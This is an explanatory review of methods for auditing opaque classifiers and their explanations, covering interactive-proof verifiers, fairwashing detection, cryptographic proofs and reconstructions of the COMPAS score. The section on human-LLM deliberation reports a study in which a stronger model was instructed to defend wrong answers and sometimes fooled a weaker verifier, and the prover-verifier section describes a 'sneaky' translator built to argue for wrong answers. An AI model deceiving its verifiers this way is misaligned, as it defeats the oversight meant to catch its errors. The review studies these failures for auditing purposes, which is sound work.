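The pixel version's results on CIFAR-100 show why an auditor should never accept a soundness figure alone. Arthur can avoid nearly all wrong answers by outputting "Don't know!" most of the time. The concept version is much more useful. It beats the ordinary network on two data sets, but this does not show that proving reasons improves accuracy, because its concepts come from CLIP, a large model already trained on huge numbers of captioned images.

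Turan and colleagues also tested their system with training images in which a misleading clue accompanied a class. When every training image followed this pattern, the system scored 94.2% on images without the clue, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary classifier using the same concepts. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the system scored 97.1% and the ordinary classifier 94.8%. Morgana can apparently help Arthur discard a false clue, but only if some training images break the pattern.

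The concept version does not solve the problem of the two unknowns, κ and α. Turan and colleagues state that these cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the bound to motivate their method but do not calculate it in their experiments. Their explanations also depend on the program that names the concepts, which may be wrong or biased. Risk scores based on tables of age, charges and arrests need this naming step less because their features already have names.

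### Arguments in words

Language models can give a written argument instead of a selection of features. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained one to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. It was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by training a solver to get the right answer, then training a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. A "sneaky" version of the translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, so the verifier learns to resist them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and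 colleagues describe was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason at length before writing its proof, which may account for part of the difference.

This design comes closer to explaining an existing model, because the solver stays fixed. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which happened 99.8% of the time, even if its argument is completely different. A reader would learn whether the answer stands up to checking, but not how the solver found it. They also did not test whether people could follow the translations more easily.

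### A person as the verifier

In court, the verifier would be a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to this situation. In its example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions, then picks one at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

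Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model replies adequately and the person checks correctly.

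Strengthening one of these guarantees weakens the other, because every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a δ of 5% and a person who performs 90% of checks correctly, the rule requires more than 300 passed checks, so the guaranteed probability of accepting a conflict-free schedule is practically zero. The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. In another example, where each check catches a wrong matrix product at least half the time, five checks are enough, although the human reliability figures in that example are assumed.

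Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier and told a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. The verifier accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when the stronger model was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. On an even harder set of questions, with an honest prover, the verifier accepted 32% of wrong first answers without a revision and only 25% of right ones. The verifier did not follow the prescribed checks in any of these tests, so the results do not test the theorems, but they show that a verifier's approval can be worthless when the subject is too difficult for it.

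A defendant's lawyer could use random checks to test a claim that every entry in a file matches the court records. A claim about a whole classifier, such as "this score never depends on race", is harder to certify. It concerns how the program behaves on every input, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their guarantees may be unavailable for such claims.

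## Can an auditor trust explanations supplied by the provider?

An applicant who is refused a loan may want an explanation in order to contest the refusal, while the bank would prefer one that gives no grounds for doing so. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such a situation adversarial and includes bail and sentencing decisions among its examples. In a cooperative situation, both sides want the most informative explanation. For example, a company that builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it has no reason to mislead them.

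The provider's conflict of interest matters when a decision has no single correct explanation that anybody could check. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is true of complicated classifiers, that the provider can therefore choose among many explanations, and that the recipient cannot tell whether the choice was fair.

### Many explanations to choose from

Each explanation method measures something different about the classifier, and nothing in the classifier makes one measurement the true reason for a decision. Even a single method can produce many explanations to choose from. On a German credit data set with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

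The provider picks the classifier as well as the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. On a diabetes data set, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their Shapley values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the credit data, for a typical applicant who got the same decision from both models, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. An auditor would find it hard to object to the provider's choice of classifier, because the provider could defend either model as reasonable, yet each would produce a different set of explanations.

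The recipient of an explanation sees only the result. On a breast cancer data set, the Shapley values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Suppose the provider of the invented classifier fears a complaint about age discrimination. It can tell the 23-year-old with a non-violent charge that the rating would have been low without the prior arrest. It can tell the other 23-year-old, who has a prior arrest and a violent charge, that anyone with a violent charge is rated high. Both explanations are true, but neither reveals that the classifier uses age. A dishonest provider can also do more than select among true explanations. Several studies have shown that it can manipulate explanations to make a biased classifier look harmless.

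People may also infer more from a correct explanation than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that an account balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000 would have been enough. The applicant will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold after two years of saving. Both assumptions are safe if the classifier behaves simply, but the applicant cannot know whether it does.

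Günther and colleagues propose that providers state the limits of each explanation on a card. In their example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the provider advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks in it. The provider adds that this advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. The conflict of interest remains because the provider writes the card. But an auditor with query access can test whether the advice holds, because one refusal within the stated limits would disprove it.

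Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the classifier should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for questions such as whether two groups fare differently, but it is too broad as a general rule. An auditor can expose a false counterfactual with one query, by submitting the input it describes, and the results in *XAudit* show that truthful counterfactuals can save many queries. But the auditor cannot conclude anything about a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged, because the provider may not have reported a smaller change that included it.

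### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Most people affected by a classifier cannot query it, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many people this would take.

A local explanation of a decision about a person x can be treated as a pair consisting of a region R that contains x and a simple rule g that should give the same decisions as the classifier f inside that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's conditions, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For LIME, the region is the neighbourhood of x, and the rule is the linear formula. Shapley values do not fit this definition because they don't specify a region.

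Two quantities describe such an explanation:

- The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the classifier disagree, P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R).
- The local mass is the share of all people who fall in the region, P(x′ in R).

An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision, and its local mass is its coverage. The 23-year-old's anchor, "under 25 and prior arrest", has a local loss of 0 and a local mass of 0.25. A low loss is of little use without some mass, because a region that contains only the person explained has no loss but explains nothing. The locality λ of a set of explanations is the smallest local mass among them.

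The auditor receives a random sample of n people with their decisions and explanations. The auditor chooses a local loss γ above which an explanation is unacceptable, then estimates the share of people with unacceptable explanations. The tolerance ε₁ allows some error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ allows some error in the estimated share.

To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people in the same region. If the sample contains none, the explanation could be pure invention and nobody would know. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that whatever procedure the auditor uses, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if

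n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. This holds even when every explanation is as simple as an anchor.

The proof shows that an auditor cannot rely on combining weak evidence from one or two people in each of thousands of regions. It constructs classifiers for which a few people from a region provide no evidence about whether that region's explanation is good. The proof assumes at least one finely graded feature, such as exact income, so it does not cover the invented classifier.

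They also give a procedure that works with enough data. The auditor splits the sample in two and uses the people in one half to check the explanations given to the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so explanations whose smallest region covers one person in 1,000 need about ten times as much data as explanations whose smallest region covers one in 100.

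In a file of 5,000 defendants, the average anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues found on prison data would cover 340 people for the logistic regression and 55 for the neural network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor could estimate the local loss of an anchor of that size to within about 7 percentage points for the logistic regression and 18 for the neural network, with 95% confidence. A margin of 18 points is too wide to confirm a promised precision of 95%, and many anchors cover fewer people than the average one.

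### Regions that contain almost nobody

Explanations can be far more local than this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which each person has d numerical features and is therefore a point in d-dimensional space. A third of the points lie on each of three spheres with the same centre and nearly the same radius. The classifier gives one label to points on the inner and outer spheres and the other label to points on the middle one.

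An explanation for someone on the outer sphere could be a linear rule that applies within a ball around that person. The rule's boundary is flat, so it can separate the curved spheres only within a patch small enough to look nearly flat. The share of the sphere in such a patch shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d).

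| Features | Largest share of people in the region if the local loss is below 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion |

With 20 features, a reasonably accurate linear explanation covers less than one case in a billion. In a data set of all eight billion people alive, it would cover about seven at most.

The example is artificial, and its spheres are deliberately hard for a linear rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers are just as local in practice, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph is little help in explaining any other. They do not measure locality on real data.

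Explanations are easier to audit on tabular data with few features, which is common in criminal justice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable on such data. For anchors, the length of the rule matters more than the number of features. If each condition is true of half the population, independently of the others, a rule with two conditions covers a quarter of people and a rule with nine covers one in 512. A score with more than 130 inputs could therefore still have explanations that outsiders can check, as long as they are short.

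The bounds apply to an auditor who cannot choose the cases. An auditor with query access can generate cases inside a region and submit them. About 740 queries are then enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within five percentage points, however small the region, if the generated cases resemble real people and the provider answers honestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses the need for honest answers with a protocol that keeps the provider from tailoring its answers to the auditor's test set. Hiding unfairness then requires more false answers and is easier to detect.

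Even an explanation that passes all these checks may mislead. For example, the two explanations that omit age match the invented classifier perfectly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call passing such an audit necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider.

### Comparing a surrogate's errors between groups

A provider may also supply a global surrogate, for example when an auditor acting for customers who suspect discrimination demands a readable account of the classifier. Fairwashing means supplying a surrogate that makes the classifier look fairer than it is. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for fairwashing called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs the customers' data, including which of two groups each customer belongs to, as well as the classifier's decisions and the surrogate's outputs for those customers, but does not have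 to query the classifier.

The test measures the surrogate's errors separately in each group. Suppose a classifier rates 60% of group A and 40% of group B high risk. An honest surrogate reproduces 90% of the high ratings in each group and wrongly gives a high rating to 10% of the people the classifier rated low. A misleading surrogate reproduces 80% of the high ratings in group A and 95% in group B, and it wrongly gives a high rating to 5% of the low-rated people in group A and 20% in group B.

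| | Group A rated high | Group B rated high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Honest surrogate | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Misleading surrogate | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The two surrogates have overall fidelities of 90% and 86%, which are unlikely to raise suspicion. The difference in error rates between the groups is much easier to notice. FRAUD-Detect measures this difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one set of rates departs from another. The auditor suspects fairwashing if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

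The honest surrogate hides part of the gap too. If T is the share of high ratings that a surrogate reproduces and F the share of low ratings that it turns into high ones, and both are the same in the two groups, then it hides

Δ(1 + F − T)

of a gap Δ. Here that is 20 × 0.2, or 4 points. An auditor therefore cannot treat every understated gap as a sign of dishonesty.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with four types of opaque classifier, using logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. One data set was the COMPAS records, on which they trained their own classifiers. When they halved the gap shown by a decision tree surrogate for a random forest, the divergence rose fourfold.

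Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a provider who knows about the test and tries to pass it. For one classifier trained on the COMPAS records, the true gap was 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could pass with a high-fidelity surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed showed a gap of 10.7 points, so half the true gap stayed hidden. They nonetheless call their detector robust to an informed provider. Lower thresholds leave less room for deception but cause more false alarms.

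The violent-charge rule shows how a false alarm can arise. Nobody designed it to deceive, but it reproduces all of the invented classifier's high ratings for people aged 25 or older and only two thirds of those for younger people. A large divergence is good evidence that a surrogate misrepresents how the classifier treats the groups, whatever the provider intended.

FRAUD-Detect covers two groups, two classes and one definition of fairness, which is that both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. The auditor can calculate the classifier's true gap in these rates from the decisions it already has, without a surrogate, so the test is useful mainly for judging whether to believe the surrogate's other results. The test also assumes that the customers who ask for an explanation are a random sample, although people who received bad decisions are the most likely to complain.

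### Proving that the explanation came from the right model

A customer with only one decision and one explanation cannot make any of these comparisons. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider it lopsided to expect customers to prove that an explanation is wrong, and shift the work to the provider. Their system guards against providers using a different model for the explanation than for the decision, or departing from the agreed explanation method. It uses two cryptographic tools to do this without revealing the model.

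A commitment is a short string that the provider computes from the model's parameters and publishes in advance. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the provider cannot later find a different model that matches it. The provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the customer that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about the model. Such proofs are complete and sound in the same sense as the interactive proofs behind Merlin-Arthur classifiers.

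The statement to prove is that a particular LIME explanation came from the committed model. The proof covers each step of the method:

1. The variations on the customer's data are random. The provider commits to one random number beforehand, the customer sends another, and their sum determines the variations, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
2. The committed model produced the output for each variation.
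3. The weights for distance are correct. The system checks them against a table of values because proof software handles exponential functions badly.
4. The linear formula fits the outputs nearly as well as possible. The system does not solve the fitting problem again inside the proof, which would be slow. The provider supplies a second set of numbers from which the software can calculate how far the fit could be from the best one.

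Yadav and colleagues tried this on credit and income data with 14 to 23 features. For neural networks and 300 variations per explanation, the provider took at most about 1.5 minutes to create a 13-kilobyte proof, which the customer could check in about 0.12 seconds. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and converting their numbers to a form the proof software accepts reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

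They also tested a version of LIME for people far from the decision boundary. The classifier may give the same decision for every variation on such a person, so ordinary LIME can't show which features affect the decision. This version first finds a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the classifier there. Creating a proof took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the ordinary method.

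The proof shows that the provider followed the procedure, not that the procedure gives a good explanation. ExpProof could certify that even the misleading LIME explanation for the 23-year-old, which puts the charge first, was computed correctly. Yadav and colleagues state that faithfulness and stability are separate requirements. They also warn that the system cannot help if the provider has corrupted the committed model so that its explanations look innocent. Preventing this would require a further proof of how the provider trained the model.

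*ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs of training for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees. The proofs establish that the provider trained the model as declared on data it had committed to. If that data were unfair, the model would be unfair too, and the proof would still be valid.

Other projects apply similar techniques to different parts of an audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank can prove, without disclosing its declared neural network, that the network produced its credit-risk scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) presents a protocol for checking claims about which training cases influenced a model's output. The checker must retrain the model, but the number of retrainings does not grow with the size of the data set.

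In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) combine proofs with human judgement. In their example, a small image classifier decides from satellite photographs whether a forest still qualifies for carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury receives the classifier's explanation and a proof that it is genuine. The paper finds that the system is economically viable only if disputes are rare.

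The provider can instead run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that certifies which program it has run. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for reporting fair-lending statistics to US bank examiners, enclaves are faster and simpler to deploy than zero-knowledge proofs, but the examiner has to trust the company that made the hardware.

### Giving a trusted auditor more access

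The only option Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see for complex classifiers is an independent auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters and training data. The auditor can confirm that the provider implemented the explanation method properly, which Bordt and colleagues say would rule out manipulated explanations. The auditor can also retrain the model with other settings to see whether the explanations change.

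An auditor with full access to the model can produce explanations independently, and with more certainty than outsiders can. *Verified SHAP* (2026), for instance, computes proven bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. This removes doubts about the calculation, but the auditor still has to choose the comparison group. Because full access does not reveal which of many reasonable explanations is right, Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to run their own tests even when they have it.

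Providers' objection that fuller access would expose trade secrets is weaker when an audit compares groups. Ajarra and Basu prove that reconstructing a classifier from the group comparisons their audit collects is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so some classifiers may still be easy to reconstruct. It also does not extend to individual explanations. Khouna and colleagues showed that exact counterfactuals can reveal an entire decision tree.

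## What did surrogate audits find about COMPAS?

COMPAS is hard to audit with a surrogate because Northpointe keeps the formula secret, outside auditors have had no query access, and the public records contain only some of the inputs. Several research groups have still tried to reconstruct the score from one Florida county's records, and they disagree about the role of race.

### From questionnaire to score

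Northpointe created COMPAS in 1998 and became part of a company called equivant in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *COMPAS (software)*. COMPAS is a family of scales. A sample report from Northpointe has separate ratings from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism (committing another crime) and failure to appear in court, along with needs such as substance abuse. The audits concern the general recidivism score, which covers any new crime, and the violent recidivism score.

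The full questionnaire has 137 items, which staff fill in from criminal records and the defendant's answers. Agencies can select which scales they want, as Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) explains, so the questionnaire varies from place to place. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, describe the rest of the calculation from the company's documentation. The program combines groups of items into subscales, such as history of violence. It then multiplies each subscale and two ages by weights and adds them up to get a raw score. For the violent score, the company's guide for practitioners gives an equation that amounts to this:

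raw score = −w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocation and education) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

The guide has the letter w in place of every weight, so readers learn which inputs each score uses but not how much each one counts. The general score replaces the two history subscales with criminal involvement and substance abuse. Neither score includes the current charge. Race is not an item in the assessment either, according to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*.

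A 2018 article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the 137 items concern needs. Both figures can be right, because one input may be a subscale that summarises a dozen answers. The three subscales in the violent score, for example, contain 26 items in total.

Finally, the program converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population, called a norm group. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, each agency chooses its norm group with the company's guidance, from options such as jail populations, prison inmates and a composite. Wisconsin's corrections department had used the composite until it reviewed the choice in a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*. The same raw score can therefore become a different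 final score at an agency with a different norm group, so an auditor who models only the final score is modelling the norm group as well as the formula.

### The Broward County records

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica limited its analysis to the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years.

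The records do not include the questionnaire answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker added probation data from the county clerk and worked out how many items they could compute for each subscale. The appendix to their 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, lists the items.

| Subscale | Score that uses it | Items available | Examples of missing items |
|---|---|---|---|
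| Criminal involvement | general | 4 of 4 | none |
| History of violence | violent | 8 of 9 | fighting with or threatening inmates or staff |
| History of noncompliance | violent | 3 of 5 | parole violations |
| Vocation and education | both | 0 of 12 | school grades, current job |
| Substance abuse | general | 0 of 10 | whether drug treatment would help |

Apart from the two ages, outsiders have data on 4 of the 26 items used to calculate the general recidivism score and 11 of the 26 used for the violent recidivism score.

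In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by screening date and found an important mistake in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Any study that takes its outcomes from those files repeats the mistake. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the features from the raw records instead.

### ProPublica's regression

Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give the log-odds that COMPAS rated a person medium or high instead of low. The regression is therefore a surrogate for the rating, not a prediction of crime. They used data on 6,172 people for the general score and 4,020 for the violent score.

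| Feature | Weight for general score | Weight for violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white | +0.48 | +0.66 |
| Under 25 rather than 25 to 45 | +1.31 | +3.15 |
| Over 45 rather than 25 to 45 | −1.36 | −1.74 |
| Each prior offence | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| Female | +0.22 | −0.73 |
| Misdemeanour rather than felony | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| Reoffended within two years | +0.69 | +0.93 |

ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher general score, and 77% more likely to get a higher violent score, after allowing for the other features. These percentages match its model's predictions for one type of person: a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior offences who does not reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high general score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% higher. With five prior offences,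 the chances are 45% and 57%, so the relative difference shrinks to 26% even though the model's weight for race is the same.

The last row of the table, whether the defendant later reoffended, is unusual for a surrogate because it couldn't be known at the time of scoring. Including it makes sense for testing whether black and white defendants who later behaved alike had received similar ratings, but it makes the regression less useful as a description of the formula.

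Larson and colleagues also compared the ratings directly with whether defendants reoffended, which requires no surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression for the general score on their rebuilt data, using 5,759 people with two full years of follow-up. The weight for being black was 0.52, slightly larger than ProPublica's. The weight for women fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. The race result is therefore reproducible, and the dispute is about what causes it.

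### Curves for race, age and sex

Tan and colleagues applied Distill-and-Compare to the same records. The mimic model of the COMPAS scores and the outcome model of actual reoffending showed very similar effects for the number of prior offences. But the mimic model assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may reflect historical discrimination, which would make them a poor standard for judging the scores.

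Sex had opposite effects in the two models. The mimic model overstated women's risk and understated men's. ProPublica's figures are consistent with this. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The age curves of the mimic model and the outcome model matched from 20 to 70. For people aged 18 and 19, however, the mimic model predicted low risk, while the outcome model's predictions were among its highest. Only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, so there was little evidence for this part of the curves.

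All these curves come from surrogates with poor fidelity. On the 1 to 10 scale, the typical error was 2.11 points for a linear model, 2.01 for the additive model and 2.02 for a random forest. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, predicting the average for everyone would give a typical error of 2.87, so an error of 2 would mean that the surrogate reproduces only about half the variation. A more flexible model is unlikely to solve the problem, because the random forest did no better than the additive model.

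To find the cause, Tan and colleagues tested for missing features and found a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 between the two models' errors. The test was clearly positive only for these records. They also varied the amount of data. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Missing features therefore seem to matter more than the number of cases. This fits the table of subscales, in which the items on work, education and drugs are all missing.

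### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues looked for a part of the formula that they could recover without the missing items. Suppose a raw score is −0.05 × age plus points for everything else, which can't be negative. The lowest possible score for a 30-year-old is then −1.5, which is the score of someone with no points. An auditor who plots the lowest score at each age will see the age term by itself, without knowing how anyone earns points.

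To apply this idea to COMPAS, they had to make four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- The subscale terms are never negative.
- The lowest score at any age belongs to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscales all contribute zero.
- The records contain at least one such person for most ages.

The lowest COMPAS scores form a curve, but they would lie on a straight line if the formula in the company's guide were exact. Rudin and colleagues approximated the curve with straight segments, using data from 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent score, after removing fewer than ten outliers from each.

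| Score | Ages | Fitted age term |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| General | 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| Violent | 47.91 and over | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

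One more year of age lowers the violent score by 0.205 points at 20 but by only 0.026 at 60.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody outside the company can see whether these people had zero on the missing items. Rudin and colleagues point out that at many ages, several people share the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if their questionnaire answers added different numbers of points. They also checked whether the curve arose because the data contain more young people, and so more extreme scores at young ages. Limiting the sample to 150 people per age hardly changed the curve.

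A systematic link between age and the missing items could still distort the estimated age term. The vocation and education subscale covers diplomas and recent work. If hardly any 18-year-olds give the lowest-risk answers, the lowest scores at that age will be too high and the age term will look too steep. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the finding that the relationship is nonlinear.

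### Race after removing age

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term from each raw score and tried to predict the remainder from the available criminal history items, with and without race. The table gives the typical errors in raw-score points.

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
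| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. For every model that used race, they had found one without it that was almost as accurate.

That conclusion is stronger than the table can support. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%, and even a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. About half the defendants were black. If race were unrelated to the other features, a gap of g points between black defendants and everyone else would reduce the squared error by g²/4. For the linear model of the general score,

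g²/4 = 0.573² − 0.562²

which gives a gap of about 0.22 points. According to the fitted age term, this is as much as being four years younger for someone under 33. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a model can predict the scores almost as well without race even if black and white defendants with the same age and record get different scores on average.

The criminal history items also explained little of the remainder. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a violent score of 1. Risk factors that outsiders cannot see could explain a score that looks too high, but not a very low one if, as the company's guide indicates, only the two ages can reduce the score. Rudin and colleagues suspect that staff entered some data incorrectly or left some out, but they acknowledge that their own data may be flawed or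 that they may have computed the items differently from the county.

### The developer's replies

In a letter to ProPublica, Northpointe criticised the analysis's methods and defended the test's accuracy. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the company declined to share its calculations but disclosed that its formula included education and employment. Outside researchers also objected to the analysis, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

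In a longer response, the company defended COMPAS by a different standard of fairness, predictive parity, which requires that people with the same rating reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica's standard requires that people who behaved alike afterwards had received similar ratings. An imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. The company's case is supported by part of ProPublica's own analysis, in which the ratings put 62.5% of pairs of white defendants and 62.3% of pairs of black defendants in the right order.

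Two Northpointe representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, replied to the age reconstruction in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote their main objections and answer them:

- The company said the equation in its guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answer that practitioners could easily take an equation literally. They also read this reply as a sign that the formula does transform age, as they had inferred.
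- The company said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues redid part of the analysis with charges from the same date grouped into one arrest. The lowest general scores then rose more clearly with criminal involvement, so their earlier finding of a weak link to criminal history may be partly due to how they had counted.
- The company noted that the comparisons with and without age had always included age at first arrest, which is related to age. Rudin and colleagues answer that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.
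- The company said that every agency using its tools has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answer that this does not include the defendant. In Wisconsin, for example, the report given to a sentencing court only warns that the company treats the weights as proprietary.

The first exchange is the most informative for an auditor. Nobody outside the company had the formula, but the reply supports the inference that its age term is nonlinear. The reply does not confirm the fitted numbers.

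### Why the reconstructions disagree

| | Larson and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Rudin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they modelled | medium or high rating | score from 1 to 10 | raw score |
| How they modelled age | three bands | flexible curve | line segments along the lowest scores |
| How they treated missing items | left them out | left them out, then tested for them | assumed they add nothing to the lowest scores |
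| Result for race | higher ratings for black defendants | more risk for black defendants than outcomes justify | little gain in accuracy from adding race |

Rudin and colleagues blame part of ProPublica's result on its age bands. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the 25-to-45 band, so ProPublica's model treats them alike. The reconstructed general score differs by 0.34 points between them. A regression that cannot attribute this difference to age will attribute some of it to race. (The 2018 preprint criticised ProPublica for assuming a straight line for age. The 2020 version correctly refers to three bands.)

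Coarse age bands are probably not the whole explanation, though, because Tan and colleagues allowed the effect of age to take any shape and still found a difference by race. Their result is more likely to reflect the missing questionnaire items, which can create a race effect in a surrogate even if the formula never uses race. Suppose being out of work adds w points to a score. Among people of the same age and record, a share u_A of group A and u_B of group B are out of work. A surrogate that includes group membership but not employment will give group A an extra

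w × (u_A − u_B)

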